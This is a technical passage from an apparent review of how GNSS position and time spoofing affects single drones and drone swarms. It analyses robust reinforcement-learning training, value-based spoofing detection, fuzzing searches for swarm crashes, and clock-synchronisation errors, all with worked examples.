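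$$\delta = r + \gamma\,Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)$$

$Q(o,a)$ is the critic's estimate before a step. The other two terms form a second estimate of the same value, made after the step from the reward $r$ the drone received and the critic's discounted estimate for the next observation $o'$ and action $a'$. If $Q(o,a) = -10$, $r = -0.5$ and $Q(o',a') = -9$, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the error is −0.5 − 8.91 + 10 = 0.59.

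Panda and colleagues train the critic so that its errors under the new, stronger perturbations resemble those under the previous, milder ones, whereas standard training pushes these errors towards zero. This is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns from new data. They take 128 errors from the old critic and 128 from the current one, square and scale them, sort both lists, and average the differences between matching entries. For the lists 1, 2, 4 and 2, 2, 7, the differences are 1, 0 and 3, which average 1.33. This average estimates the Wasserstein-1 distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Training reduces it by changing only the current critic, which then serves as the old critic at the next level.

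The policies earned less reward when the limit rose in steps of 1 or 2 instead of 0.25, which Panda and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. They stopped raising the limit at $\varepsilon = 4$. Stopping at 3 or 5 gave a similar average number of conflicts with obstacles, but the number varied more between flights.

Panda and colleagues tested the adapted policy under two kinds of spoofing, one with a fixed offset and one whose offset changes with the drone's surroundings to steer it towards an obstacle. The adapted policy succeeded in about 99 to 100% of flights, compared with 20 to 24% for the best of the existing robust methods. A flight counted as a success if the drone reached the goal within 500 steps, even if it came too close to an obstacle on the way. They counted these conflicts separately. In 100 flights with eight moving obstacles and a fixed offset, the adapted policies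 had fewer conflicts on average than the policy they started from.

The difference in success rates is very large, but it comes from one simulated task and from the group's own versions of the competing methods. The group leaves repeat training from different random starting points for future work, which matters because reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between training runs.

Panda and colleagues also derive a limit, based on how much the temporal-difference errors change, on how far performance can fall under interference that the policy has never encountered. In one step of the proof, they infer that situations with similar errors also have similar possible drone movements. The mathematics supports only the reverse inference, from similar movements to similar errors, because a temporal-difference error is a single number and very different situations can produce the same one.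 If the drone calculates its reward from the reported position, the 30-metre offset is an example, since the errors look normal all the way to the wrong place.

### Why the ordinary policy beat the robust ones

The first version of the paper lists average rewards, where numbers closer to zero are better. The middle column shows rewards when the search procedure alters the observations with $\varepsilon = 4$, and the last column shows rewards under a fixed spoofing offset.

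| Training method | Searched perturbations | Fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −53 | −71 |
| Opponent adds to every action | −89 | −307 |
| Opponent sometimes takes over | −74 | −248 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | −56 | −363 |
| Adversarial meta-learning | −59 | −328 |
| Curriculum adaptation | −49 | −60 |

Under the fixed offset, a policy with no special protection did far better than four designed to withstand interference. The small size of the offset explains much of this. By the formula at the start of this section, an offset of 0.05 units should make an ordinary policy miss the goal by about 0.05 units, and the drone counts as having arrived if it is within 0.5 units. Scaled to a flight of one kilometre, the offset would be about 4 metres, which is close to the error of a normal receiver. The ordinary policy was therefore barely disturbed and kept flying the efficient routes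 it had learned.

The robust policies probably scored badly because they didn't reach the goal. A drone loses points at every step in proportion to its remaining distance, so one that scored near −300 was probably still far away after hundreds of steps. Panda and colleagues similarly attribute the lower scores of two robust methods in the middle column to inefficient paths, although these policies had fewer conflicts. Two of the other methods trained against interference with actions rather than false observations.

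Zhang and colleagues' method encourages a policy to act similarly on inputs that differ by no more than a limit, which Panda and colleagues set at 4. If that limit is in the same units as the drone's position, the policy learned to treat positions up to 4 units apart along each axis as nearly equivalent, so it could hardly steer to within half a unit of a goal.

However, caution can't fully explain why a steady offset in particular hurt the robust policies, because the same policies scored between −56 and −89 under the searched perturbations. Scores from flights with accurate positions would help separate the effect of spoofing from any reward lost because of the training method, but the table of rewards doesn't include them.

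### Detecting a slow drift from the value estimates

A policy that can't withstand a false position may still help detect it. Panda and Guo saw the critic's value estimates fall under spoofing and built a detector around that fall. In normal flight, the estimates rise towards zero as the drone approaches its goal, because fewer penalties remain.

The detector uses a method called Bayesian online change point detection. It divides the series of estimates $q_1, q_2, \dots$ into runs, each with its own average, and at every step it calculates how probable it is that the current run began $l$ steps ago:

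$$P(l_t = l+1) \propto P(l_{t-1}=l)\,(1-H)\,p(q_t \mid \mu_l)$$

$$P(l_t = 0) \propto \sum_{l} P(l_{t-1}=l)\,H\,p(q_t \mid \mu_l)$$

$H$ is the assumed chance of a change at any step, and $p(q_t \mid \mu_l)$ measures how well the new estimate fits a run of length $l$ with average $\mu_l$. The first line applies when the run continues, and the second when a new one begins. If the estimates drop to a lower level, they fit long runs with the old average poorly. They soon fit a new run better, so its probability grows, and the detector raises an alarm when the most probable run length falls below a threshold.

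Panda and Guo tested the detector on 20 simulated flights. The spoofing pulled the reported position away from the true one over 50 steps, and the detector's accuracy was close to 100%. Two of the three alternatives they tested often missed the spoofing: the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from a running average, and thresholds on signal measurements. The third, a neural network trained to reproduce normal sequences, raised more false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the signal thresholds, because the simulation assumes that the false signals match real ones in strength and timing.

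The reported position in this test drifts slowly at first, but after 50 steps it stays at one fixed point however the drone moves, which is very unusual. From then on the drone never appears to get closer to the goal, so the value estimates never recover. A 30-metre offset that grew slowly and then stopped growing would affect the estimates much less. The drone would still approach its apparent goal at the normal rate, and the estimates would rise towards zero as usual.

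The detector therefore helps with unfamiliar inputs but helps little with false inputs that look ordinary. An alarm also doesn't give the drone its true position. Panda and Guo leave switching to other sensors for future work.

### When nothing reveals the offset

Training can't teach a policy to correct fully for a false position when its sensors can't distinguish between the possible offsets. Suppose the offset is 30 metres either to the east or to the west, and every sensor gives the same readings in both cases. The policy then takes the same actions and stops at the same reported position. Its true positions in the two cases are 60 metres apart, so it misses the goal by 30 metres or more in at least one of them. Even if the policy chooses actions at random or remembers earlier observations, its average miss is still 30 metres or more in at least one case.

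An ordinary policy that flies to the reported goal misses by exactly 30 metres either way. No policy can have a smaller worst-case miss, so robust training can't improve on it.

Robust training can still make a policy keep farther away from obstacles. If the reported position may be off by up to 30 metres in any direction, the drone has to stay an extra 30 metres from any obstacle it locates only by coordinates. A gap between two mapped buildings must be at least 60 metres wide, plus the drone's own width and normal clearance. In a narrower gap, no policy can guarantee safety without another sensor.

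Making a policy less sensitive to its inputs has a cost as well. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss in value from false observations is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\; D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in a single step and $D$ is the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities for a true state and for any permitted alteration of it. $D$ runs from 0 for identical choices to 1 for completely different ones. Their training method penalises such differences, and it made policies considerably more robust in tests on video games and simulated robots.

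The formula is of little use for navigation, though. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $D$ is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$. The loss can never exceed $200\,R_{\max}$, because the total discounted reward lies between $-100\,R_{\max}$ and $+100\,R_{\max}$, so the formula adds information only when $D$ is below about 1%. A policy whose actions change so little over 30 metres acts almost the same at the goal as it does 30 metres away.

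*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a policy's observations have the same statistical distribution with and without interference, no detector using only those observations can do better than guessing. Staying undetectable limits the harm an attacker can do, however. In a small example with two possible states, unrestricted false observations cut the average reward from 1 to 0, while perfectly undetectable ones cut it to 1/6. Franzmeyer and colleagues also find that robust training can fail against large alterations to the observations, and call for defences in the hardware and the wider system. On a drone, that could mean a sensor that doesn't depend on satellite signals.

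If no such sensor is available, a drone can plan for the worst position within an assumed limit. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tried this in simulated city traffic with about 65 drones per episode. Each drone follows a fixed route, and a learned policy only decides whether to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The policy trained with accurate positions. In the tests, false positions and speeds made other drones seem farther away and less of a threat than they were. (*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) instead trains the drones' policies under such conditions.)

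Zongo and Wei altered the policy's input but not the policy itself. Before each decision, their filter moves the reported positions of the drone and its neighbour towards each other by the assumed maximum error, and adjusts their reported speeds so that they seem to approach each other faster. With an assumed maximum error of 42 metres along each axis, near-collisions (passes within 100 metres) fell from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02. At the highest level of interference, the true maximum error was 60 metres, more than the filter assumed, but near-collisions still fell from 0.67 to 0.08.

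A second filter used the same worst-case positions but overrode the policy's actions with a hand-written safety rule, and it brought almost no improvement. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the rule looking only one step ahead, while the policy has learned to resolve conflicts over many steps.

The margin does harm when it isn't needed. With accurate signals, the input filter raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. The margin also fails when the assumed limit on errors is far too small. With a limit of 6 metres, near-collisions remained frequent once errors could reach 15 metres. Lima's developers describe offsets of several kilometres, and a margin that large would leave a drone almost nowhere to fly.

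## How does a false position spread through a group of drones?

Drones in a group steer partly by each other's positions. *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a common arrangement in which each drone broadcasts its GNSS position and adjusts its flight using the positions its neighbours report and the distances it measures to them. One drone's false position can therefore change the course of drones whose own receivers work correctly.

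Suppose drone $i$ is at $p_i$ and reports $p_i+b_i$, while drone $j$ is at $p_j$ and reports $p_j+b_j$. If drone $i$ works out its separation from drone $j$ by subtracting one report from the other, it gets

$$(p_i+b_i)-(p_j+b_j) = (p_i-p_j)+(b_i-b_j)$$

Subtracting two drones' reported positions gives their true separation plus the difference between the offsets in those positions. Equal offsets therefore cancel, however large they are, but even small offsets can do harm if they differ. Ordinary satellite errors partly cancel because drones that fly close together and use the same satellites have nearly the same atmospheric delays and satellite clock errors. Errors from reflections and receiver noise vary from drone to drone and don't cancel.

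Inside GNSS's *Breaking the Formation* notes that spoofing can make a group of drones collide and collapse, or push it off course. Which happens depends largely on $b_i-b_j$, the difference between the position errors that spoofing causes in drones $i$ and $j$.

### Two drones 20 metres apart

Drones A and B fly north, with B 20 metres east of A. Both rely on reported positions and follow three rules: fly to the goal, avoid collisions, and stay together at a spacing of 20 metres. Each rule produces a velocity, and each drone flies at the weighted sum of the three velocities.

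| Situation | Calculated separation | Staying together | Avoiding collisions | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B is spoofed, 10 m to the east | 30 m | pulls A and B towards each other | doesn't react | B ends 10 m west of its place |
| All receivers report nearly the same point | about 0 m | doesn't react | pushes hard in arbitrary directions | both drones fly the same heading |
| Both have the same offset, 30 m to the east | 20 m | works normally | works normally between A and B | both end 30 m west of their places |

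When only B is spoofed, A and B move closer until they appear to be 20 metres apart, but the real gap is then 10 metres. An eastward offset of 20 metres would make them collide while their reported spacing looked correct. With a westward offset of 10 metres, the drones seem too close and move apart, possibly towards other neighbours.

The second row describes a single transmitter that sends false signals for all the satellites. Park and Yoo (2026) explain in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* that every drone then computes nearly the same position, so the reported formation collapses. A drone's distance from the transmitter delays every signal equally and so affects only the receiver's clock term, as with rebroadcast signals.

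The measured separation between the drones is zero, so the avoidance rule reacts as strongly as it can. But a separation of zero has no direction, so receiver noise determines which way each drone turns. The measured separation stays at zero as the drones move apart, because their satellite receivers keep giving the same position. The rule for staying together therefore doesn't bring them back, even if they scatter over a kilometre. On a real drone, the state estimator may reject the satellite reading because it contradicts the inertial sensors.

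A common offset doesn't make A and B more likely to hit each other, but the whole formation flies to the wrong place, where it can hit a mast that it locates by coordinates or another group of drones with correct positions. A group that compares only relative positions can't detect an exact common offset. Such an offset is an idealisation, though, because it would require transmitters as far away as the satellites. According to Park and Yoo, a separate transmitter for each satellite can move a group while roughly keeping its shape. Their results come from simulation, but they cite an earlier experiment in which two receivers about 10 metres apart kept their relative distance with an average error of 0.97 metres.

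Interference may also affect only some of the drones in a group. Suppose A has an offset of 30 metres to the east and B has none. A then reports a position 10 metres east of B when it is really 20 metres west of B. Each drone's avoidance rule moves it away from where the other appears to be, and so towards where the other really is. By the time the drones appear to be far enough apart, the true gap has shrunk from 20 metres to 10. The same offset would be harmless to the formation if every drone had it, but it can cause a near miss at the edge of the affected area.

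### How a correct drone leaves its path

A simplified model shows how B's false position moves A. Let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the distances by which each drone appears to be east of its planned track. One term in each drone's sideways velocity returns it to its track, and a second restores the spacing:

$$v_A = -0.1\,y_A + 0.2\,(y_B-y_A)$$

$$v_B = -0.1\,y_B + 0.2\,(y_A-y_B)$$

Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second, and the two weights are invented. If B suddenly gets an offset of 10 metres to the east, $y_A$ is 0 and $y_B$ is 10. A starts to fly east at 2 metres per second, and B flies west at 3. Solving the equations gives A's distance from its track after $t$ seconds:

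$$y_A = 5\left(e^{-0.1t}-e^{-0.5t}\right)$$

A is farthest from its track after about 4 seconds, at 2.7 metres, and then slowly returns, although its own position reading was correct throughout. B ends up 10 metres west of its track, where both drones' reported positions look right. When the offset disappears, B seems to jump the other way and pulls A about 2.7 metres to the west. If A had another neighbour, C, on its far side, C would follow A's real movement by a smaller amount, so the disturbance would spread beyond the drones next to B. Without the term that returns each drone to its track, A would stay 5 metres off course.

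A detour of 2.7 metres is harmless in open sky, but it can cause a crash if a mast stands 2 metres east of A's track, even though A has the mast's correct position. The avoidance rule pushes A west while the rule for staying together pulls it east, and the outcome depends on how the two rules are weighted. Designers usually choose those weights for flights in which the reported positions are roughly right.

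### Searching simulated missions for crashes

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, searched systematically for such crashes. In SwarmLab, a simulator of drone groups, they gave a single drone a false position 5 or 10 metres to one side. They counted a mission as vulnerable if this made another drone crash or stop making progress. No mission had a collision without spoofing.

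They tested two hand-written sets of rules. The version of the Vicsek rules they used emphasises matching neighbours' velocities, and other researchers have flown it on 30 real drones. In the tests, it guided the group to a destination 233.5 metres away, past one obstacle about halfway. The Olfati-Saber rules treat drones and obstacles as sources of attraction and repulsion. Under these rules, the group explored a 300-by-300-metre area with 14 obstacles. Under both sets of rules, the drones avoid collisions using GPS positions alone.

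Testing every combination of drone, direction and moment would take too long, so the researchers wrote two search tools based on fuzzing, a software-testing technique that runs a program on many varied inputs to find failures. The earlier tool, SwarmFuzzGraph, estimates which drones influence their neighbours most and then adjusts the timing of the offset step by step. It found vulnerable cases in an average of 48.8% of the Vicsek missions and in none of the Olfati-Saber missions.

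The newer tool, SwarmFuzzBinary, compares a normal mission with one in which the offset lasts throughout. If another drone passes an obstacle on the left in one mission and on the right in the other, an offset of some intermediate duration probably leads to a collision, and the tool narrows the range of durations to find it. It found vulnerable cases in 60.2% of the Vicsek missions and 86.5% of the Olfati-Saber missions. Each percentage in the table comes from 100 missions.

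| Rules and tool | Offset | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzGraph | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzGraph | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzBinary | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzBinary | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber, SwarmFuzzBinary | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber, SwarmFuzzBinary | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

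In the Vicsek missions, the drones that crashed hit the obstacle. When the spoofed drone appeared to move away, a neighbour followed to keep the formation and hit the obstacle, because the Vicsek rules put keeping formation ahead of avoiding obstacles.

The Olfati-Saber rules have the opposite priority, yet they failed too. In one case, the false position drew a drone towards an obstacle. The drone stopped in time, but other drones hemmed it in and one flew into it. In another, a drone following the false position swerved around an obstacle and into the path of a drone that was exploring the area. Stronger obstacle avoidance isn't enough by itself, because an evasive manoeuvre can cause another conflict.

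The offsets that caused these crashes are close to normal positioning errors, and many spoofing detectors for single drones ignore offsets below 10 metres. Offsets this small can still matter because the drones fly so close to obstacles. In an early version of the work, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2022) reported that the drone that later crashed had normally cleared the obstacle by only 1 to 5 metres. The spoofed drone also sends the same false position to all its neighbours, so methods that look for a drone sending different positions to different neighbours don't catch it.

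The percentages are the share of missions in which a determined search found at least one harmful case, not the chance that spoofing one drone causes a crash. For five drones and a 10-metre offset, SwarmFuzzGraph succeeded in 49% of missions, while a search that picked the drones and timing at random succeeded in 8%, even with repeated attempts. In these searches, only one drone receives the false signals, which fits poorly with systems such as Lima that cover whole areas.

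The rise with group size is harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues attribute it to density, since every group started within the same 50-metre range and larger groups were therefore more tightly packed. But larger groups also gave the tools more chances to succeed, because five drones form 20 possible pairs of a spoofed drone and an affected one, while 15 drones form 210. The two sets of rules flew different missions, so comparing 60.2% with 86.5% doesn't show which is safer. The simulations also left out wind and other disturbances, and they added the full offset at once, which a real state estimator might reject.

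### What carries over to learned policies

The separation formula applies to any policy that calculates relative positions from reports, because it describes the policy's input, but policies may react to that input very differently. With hand-written rules, a designer can compare the weights and see that formation will outweigh avoidance. A neural network has no separate weight for each rule, so the designer has to run tests to find out how far a drone moves when a neighbour seems 10 metres farther away. Training might produce wider safety margins than a human designer would choose, or narrower ones because they save time.

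Some learned policies also pass information on faster. *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network that learned to imitate a flocking rule that had access to every drone's position and velocity. Each drone's input includes its neighbours' relative positions and data relayed through several exchanges between neighbours. A false position can therefore reach a distant drone's calculations before any drone in between has changed course. In the example with A, B and C, C reacted only after A had moved.

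The kind of offset also affects how closely a drone's input resembles its training data. A neighbour that appears 30 metres away instead of 20 is an ordinary observation, and under a common offset everything a drone calculates about its neighbours is ordinary too. A group whose members all appear to be at one point is very unusual. Many simulations end at the first collision, so a policy may have had almost no training on separations near zero, and its action there is hard to predict.

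Experiments on video games suggest that learned teams can be fragile when their members' observations disagree. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from the strategy game StarCraft, in which a team wins by concentrating on the weakest opponent. If altered observations make units pick different opponents, the team splits its effort. This disagreement is analogous to $b_i-b_j$ in a formation.

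Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) cut a learned team's win rate in StarCraft II from 98.9% to 0% by altering what one member observed (*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). They chose the changes to make that member take harmful actions. This interference is far more precise than adding the same offset to a position.

A team can also fail because one member behaves badly, even if all the observations are accurate. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) reports that a single hostile agent misled most of a learned team, in simulation and in real robot swarms. A spoofed drone that flies off course could have a similar effect, although it wouldn't be choosing its movements to mislead the others.

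None of these experiments measured how often one drone's false satellite position causes crashes among other drones that use a learned policy. Yao and colleagues' tools could in principle search for such cases, because SwarmFuzzBinary needs only the simulated flights, not the weights of the rules.

### Training a group on false broadcasts

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues used false positions to train a policy for many drones. The drones share two simulated delivery routes, each about 10 kilometres long, that cross at one point and merge at another. All the drones use the same policy, which controls only their speed, as in Zongo and Wei's tests. Once a second, it can change a drone's speed by 2.57 metres per second.

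Each drone's observation has one row of numbers for itself and one for each of up to five neighbours within 500 metres. Each row contains that drone's position, heading, speed, distance to its destination and last action. The neighbours' data come from their broadcasts, which depend on their own GPS receivers, so interference can make every row wrong at once.

In the simulation, each observation is false with probability $R$. A false observation can shift each position coordinate by up to 60 metres, each speed by up to 2 metres per second and each heading by up to 5 degrees. The 60-metre limit comes from errors measured among tall buildings, where signals reflect off walls. If false observations shift a drone's own position and a neighbour's in opposite directions, the error in their separation can reach 120 metres along each axis. This exceeds the study's near-collision threshold, a separation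 of 100 metres.

Training needs the worst false observation within these limits. Other methods search for it in many small steps, while Zongo and colleagues use a formula. If $S$ is the true observation, $V(S)$ the value function's estimate of future reward and $\kappa$ the list of limits, the false observation is

$$\Xi = S - \kappa \odot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla V(S)\right)$$

$\nabla V(S)$ is the slope of the value estimate with respect to each number in the observation, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The formula moves every number by its full limit in the direction that lowers the estimate. For example, if the estimate rises by 0.001 for every metre that a neighbour moves east, the formula shifts the neighbour's observed position 60 metres west, and the estimate falls by 0.06.

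The formula gives the exact worst case if the value function is linear within the limits. If the function is a smooth curve, the largest possible error in the predicted value grows with the square of the limits. Sixty metres is more than half the 100-metre threshold, so the formula may miss the true worst case.

It also searches for the observation with the lowest value, roughly the traffic situation that looks most dangerous, but this may not be the observation that leads to the most dangerous action. A drone that sees a false threat may brake needlessly in front of the drone behind it, but if it sees a false gap, as in Zongo and Wei's tests, it may fly into a real conflict.

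Training has two stages. The policy first learns from accurate observations, and the researchers keep a frozen copy of it and its value function. In the second stage, they use the frozen value function to generate false observations, and $R$ takes values from 0 to 0.5. The reward always depends on the true positions, which are available in simulation.

During the second stage, two regularizers, or extra penalties, restrict how the policy can change. The invariance penalty grows when the policy's action probabilities differ between the true and the false observation. The anchoring penalty grows when the policy departs from the frozen copy on accurate observations. Both measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

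$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_u P(u)\,\ln\frac{P(u)}{Q(u)}$$

Suppose the policy slows down, holds or speeds up with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 when it gets a true observation, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when it gets the false one. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities is 0.085, and it would be zero if they were the same.

The invariance penalty comes with a guarantee. If the average divergence is at most $B$, then acting once on a false observation costs at most $Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$ on average, where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest size any value can have. For the example, this is about $0.41\,Q_{\max}$. Over a whole flight, the limit is

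$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$$

With the study's discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.35$, the example gives a limit of about $14\,Q_{\max}$. Two values can't differ by more than $2\,Q_{\max}$, so the limit is useful only when the policy's reactions to true and false observations are almost identical. The evidence for the method therefore comes mostly from the simulated flights.

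Zongo and colleagues ran 100 episodes at each level of $R$. The ordinary policy had almost no near-collisions until $R$ reached about 0.25, and the robust policy had almost none until $R$ reached about 0.35. At $R = 0.95$, the ordinary policy had about 18 near-collisions per episode and the robust policy about 5. With accurate observations, the two policies performed about equally well.

Both penalties were necessary. With only the invariance penalty, the policy had many near-collisions even when every observation was accurate, perhaps partly because a policy can satisfy this penalty by not reacting to anything. With only the anchoring penalty, it flew well at low $R$ but much worse above about 0.5. The study didn't compare the method with other kinds of robust training, so simpler methods, such as adding random noise to the positions, might work just as well.

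### False positions that last

In these simulations, whether an observation is false doesn't depend on whether the previous one was, but real spoofing usually persists. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as interference becomes more persistent.

When errors are independent, the drone has frequent chances to recover. At $R = 0.35$, a run of false observations lasts 1.5 seconds on average, and the chance that a given set of ten consecutive observations is entirely false is about 1 in 36,000. Suppose one false observation makes a drone slow down by 2.57 metres per second, and an accurate one a second later makes it speed up again. The drone falls less than 3 metres behind, which hardly matters when the threshold for a near-collision is 100 metres.

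If a lasting false position makes the drone slow down every second, its speed drops from the cruising speed of 20 metres per second to the minimum of 7.5 within about 5 seconds. After half a minute, the drone is roughly 350 metres behind where it would have been. A policy can therefore cope well with brief errors and still fail when an error of the same size lasts.

When $R$ is as high as 0.95, a run of false observations lasts 20 seconds on average, which is closer to real spoofing, but the error may not stay constant during the run. The formula recalculates it every second, and a coordinate's error can switch from 60 metres in one direction to 60 metres in the other whenever the slope changes sign. A state estimator would probably reject such a jump.

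Adding memory to the policy could make the independent errors look even easier to handle, because a policy that remembers earlier observations can learn to ignore an isolated jump that disagrees with the readings before and after it. Memory helps little against a constant offset, which shifts the whole reported track without changing its shape.

Robustness to one kind of error may not transfer to another, as the single-drone tests by Panda and colleagues showed. Researchers have started to train policies on errors that are linked over time. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) limits both the size of an error and how much it changes from one step to the next, and found that such errors had a notable effect on existing robust policies. If $b_t$ is the offset at step $t$, the additional limit is

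$$\|b_t-b_{t-1}\| \le \bar{\varepsilon}$$

A position that drifts by half a metre per reading satisfies this condition if $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is at least half a metre, but a 120-metre jump satisfies it only if $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is very large.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, apply the idea to policies that must keep a safety cost below a set limit. They argue that earlier robust methods for such policies assume independent errors and miss errors that build up. Their method reduced the safety cost under linked errors by a factor of up to 190 in four tasks. Their model allows the error to change more per step as time passes, so later errors can jump more abruptly than a gradually spoofed position would.

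Both methods train a single agent, but in a group the errors also have to be consistent between drones. When a spoofed drone broadcasts its position, every neighbour that receives the message gets the same false coordinates. Zongo and colleagues calculate a separate false observation for each receiving drone, so two neighbours can see the same drone displaced in opposite directions. A more realistic simulation of spoofing would give each drone a single, slowly changing offset and apply it to every observation that uses that drone's broadcast.

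## What goes wrong when the time is false?

A drone usually broadcasts a time with its position so that other drones can work out how old the position is. If that time comes from satellites, spoofing can falsify it too. The harm depends on which of the drone's clocks follow the satellites and on whether every drone has the same error.

Much spoofing hardly changes the time. False signals can move a reported position by 2 kilometres with timing shifts of at most about 7 microseconds, the time light takes to travel that far. The incorrect timing that Thomas Withington describes in RUSI's piece may refer only to shifts this small. But false signals can also carry a completely wrong date.

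### Clocks that follow the satellites

An autopilot typically has a free-running clock that counts microseconds since start-up and a calendar clock that keeps the date and time. In PX4, the free-running clock timestamps sensor readings and satellite time corrects only the calendar clock, according to the code in the forum thread *GPS time vs. time_since_boot in MAVLink messages (PX4)*. ArduPilot also takes its calendar time from GPS by default, but its *Clock/Time Synchronisation* lists two alternatives, an onboard clock and messages from another computer.

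This separation protects basic flight. A state estimator that combines camera images with gyroscope readings has to match each image to the readings from the same moment. If a drone turns at 90 degrees per second and the match is off by 50 milliseconds, the image and the gyroscope disagree by 4.5 degrees. A false satellite time doesn't disturb the match as long as both sensors use the free-running clock.

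Cameras and learned policies often run on a second computer, the companion computer, which has its own clock. The two computers can compare clocks without satellites, using the exchange in MAVLink's *Time Synchronization Protocol v2*. Suppose the companion sends a message at $t_1$ by its own clock, the autopilot answers with its time $s$, and the answer arrives at $t_2$. The autopilot's clock is then ahead by about

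$$s-\frac{t_1+t_2}{2}$$

The estimate is exact if both messages take equally long. Otherwise, the error is at most half the round-trip time. Mavros, a program that many companion computers use for this exchange, ignores round trips longer than 10 milliseconds, which limits the error to 5 milliseconds.

A false time causes problems when software uses the calendar clock for something that needs steady time. In October 2025, a calendar clock that changed in flight made several drones with ModalAI companion computers land or crash. In the ModalAI forum thread *voxl-mavlink-server incorrectly sets UTC clock from GPS time*, a user called Tjark posted a log in which the clock went back 74 seconds. Tjark suspected that programs on the companion computer then stopped working properly, so the autopilot left the mode in which that computer steers. When a modified program ignored the false time, the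 drone kept flying. The drones had GPS switched off, so spoofing played no part, and a ModalAI engineer suspected a software fault, but the case shows that a wrong calendar time alone can end a flight.

### How old is a neighbour's position?

Suppose drone A's clock is ahead of true time by $\tau_A$ and drone B's by $\tau_B$. B sends its position at true time $t_s$, and A uses it at $t_r$. A calculates the age of the message as

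$$(t_r+\tau_A)-(t_s+\tau_B) = (t_r-t_s)+(\tau_A-\tau_B)$$

Like position offsets, clock errors cancel if they are equal. If they differ, A misplaces B by B's speed times the difference.

For example, drone A hovers while drone B flies straight towards it at 20 metres per second. B reports that it is 60 metres away, and A uses the message 0.1 seconds later, when B is 58 metres away.

| Clocks | Calculated age | Calculated distance |
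|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.1 s | 58 m |
| B half a second behind A | 0.6 s | 48 m |
| B half a second ahead of A | −0.4 s | 68 m |
| Both ten years ahead | 0.1 s | 58 m |

An error of half a second misplaces B by 10 metres. The third row is the most dangerous, because B seems farther away than it is and A reacts half a second late. The calculated age in that row is negative, which is impossible, so software can detect the error. If the software then treats the age as zero, A places B at 60 metres, only 2 metres off. This check fails when the message is really 0.6 seconds old, because the calculated age is then a plausible 0.1 seconds.

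The error depends on B's speed over the ground, not on the closing speed. If A and B flew side by side at 20 metres per second, B would still appear 10 metres ahead of or behind its true position.

Many systems reject messages outside a permitted range of ages. If the range is zero to one second, messages take 0.1 seconds to arrive, and drone B's clock is half a second behind drone A's, A accepts B's messages as 0.6 seconds old and steers around a slightly wrong estimate of B's position. B rejects A's messages because they appear to come from 0.4 seconds in the future, so it flies without accounting for A.

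### Steps, drifts and lost time

A sudden step in satellite time is easy to detect in principle by comparing it with a free-running clock. A clock accurate to 10 parts per million gains or loses at most 10 microseconds per second, so a jump of half a second stands out. A false drift within that tolerance would take almost 14 hours to reach half a second, longer than most small drones can fly. If the software makes this comparison, gradual false time is therefore much less of a threat to message ages than gradual false position is to navigation.

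The PX4 code instead leaves the calendar clock alone when it differs only slightly from satellite time and resets it when the difference is large. This rule makes sense at start-up, because the clock may be far off. Another user of a ModalAI computer, boga, found that its clock returned to 1 January 1970 whenever the battery was disconnected, so the first correct reading moves the date by more than 50 years. But a drone following this rule would also accept a false date. The code that Tjark posted ignores any difference under ten seconds, so two such drones could disagree by several seconds even without interference, which is too much for a group that projects positions forward.

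| Clock error | Effect within the group | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Same step on every drone | message ages stay correct | compare with the free-running clock |
| Same slow drift on every drone | message ages stay correct | compare with a time source outside the group |
| Step on some drones | misplaced neighbours, rejected messages | free-running clock, impossible message ages |
| Slow drift on some drones | radio timing fails first, positions much later | exchange round-trip messages between drones |

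Shifting every drone's clock by the same amount is harmless only if all the clocks shift at the same moment. If one drone resets its clock three seconds before the others, its clock disagrees with theirs for those three seconds. A wrong date can also break encrypted links, because security certificates are valid only between certain dates.

During jamming, a drone's clock runs uncorrected from its last synchronisation, which engineers call running in holdover. If the clock gains 10 microseconds per second, it will be 50 milliseconds ahead after an 83-minute flight of 100 kilometres at 20 metres per second, enough to misplace the drone by one metre. Over the same distance, inertial navigation would be wrong by 2 kilometres at the drift rate given earlier for Russian long-range weapons.

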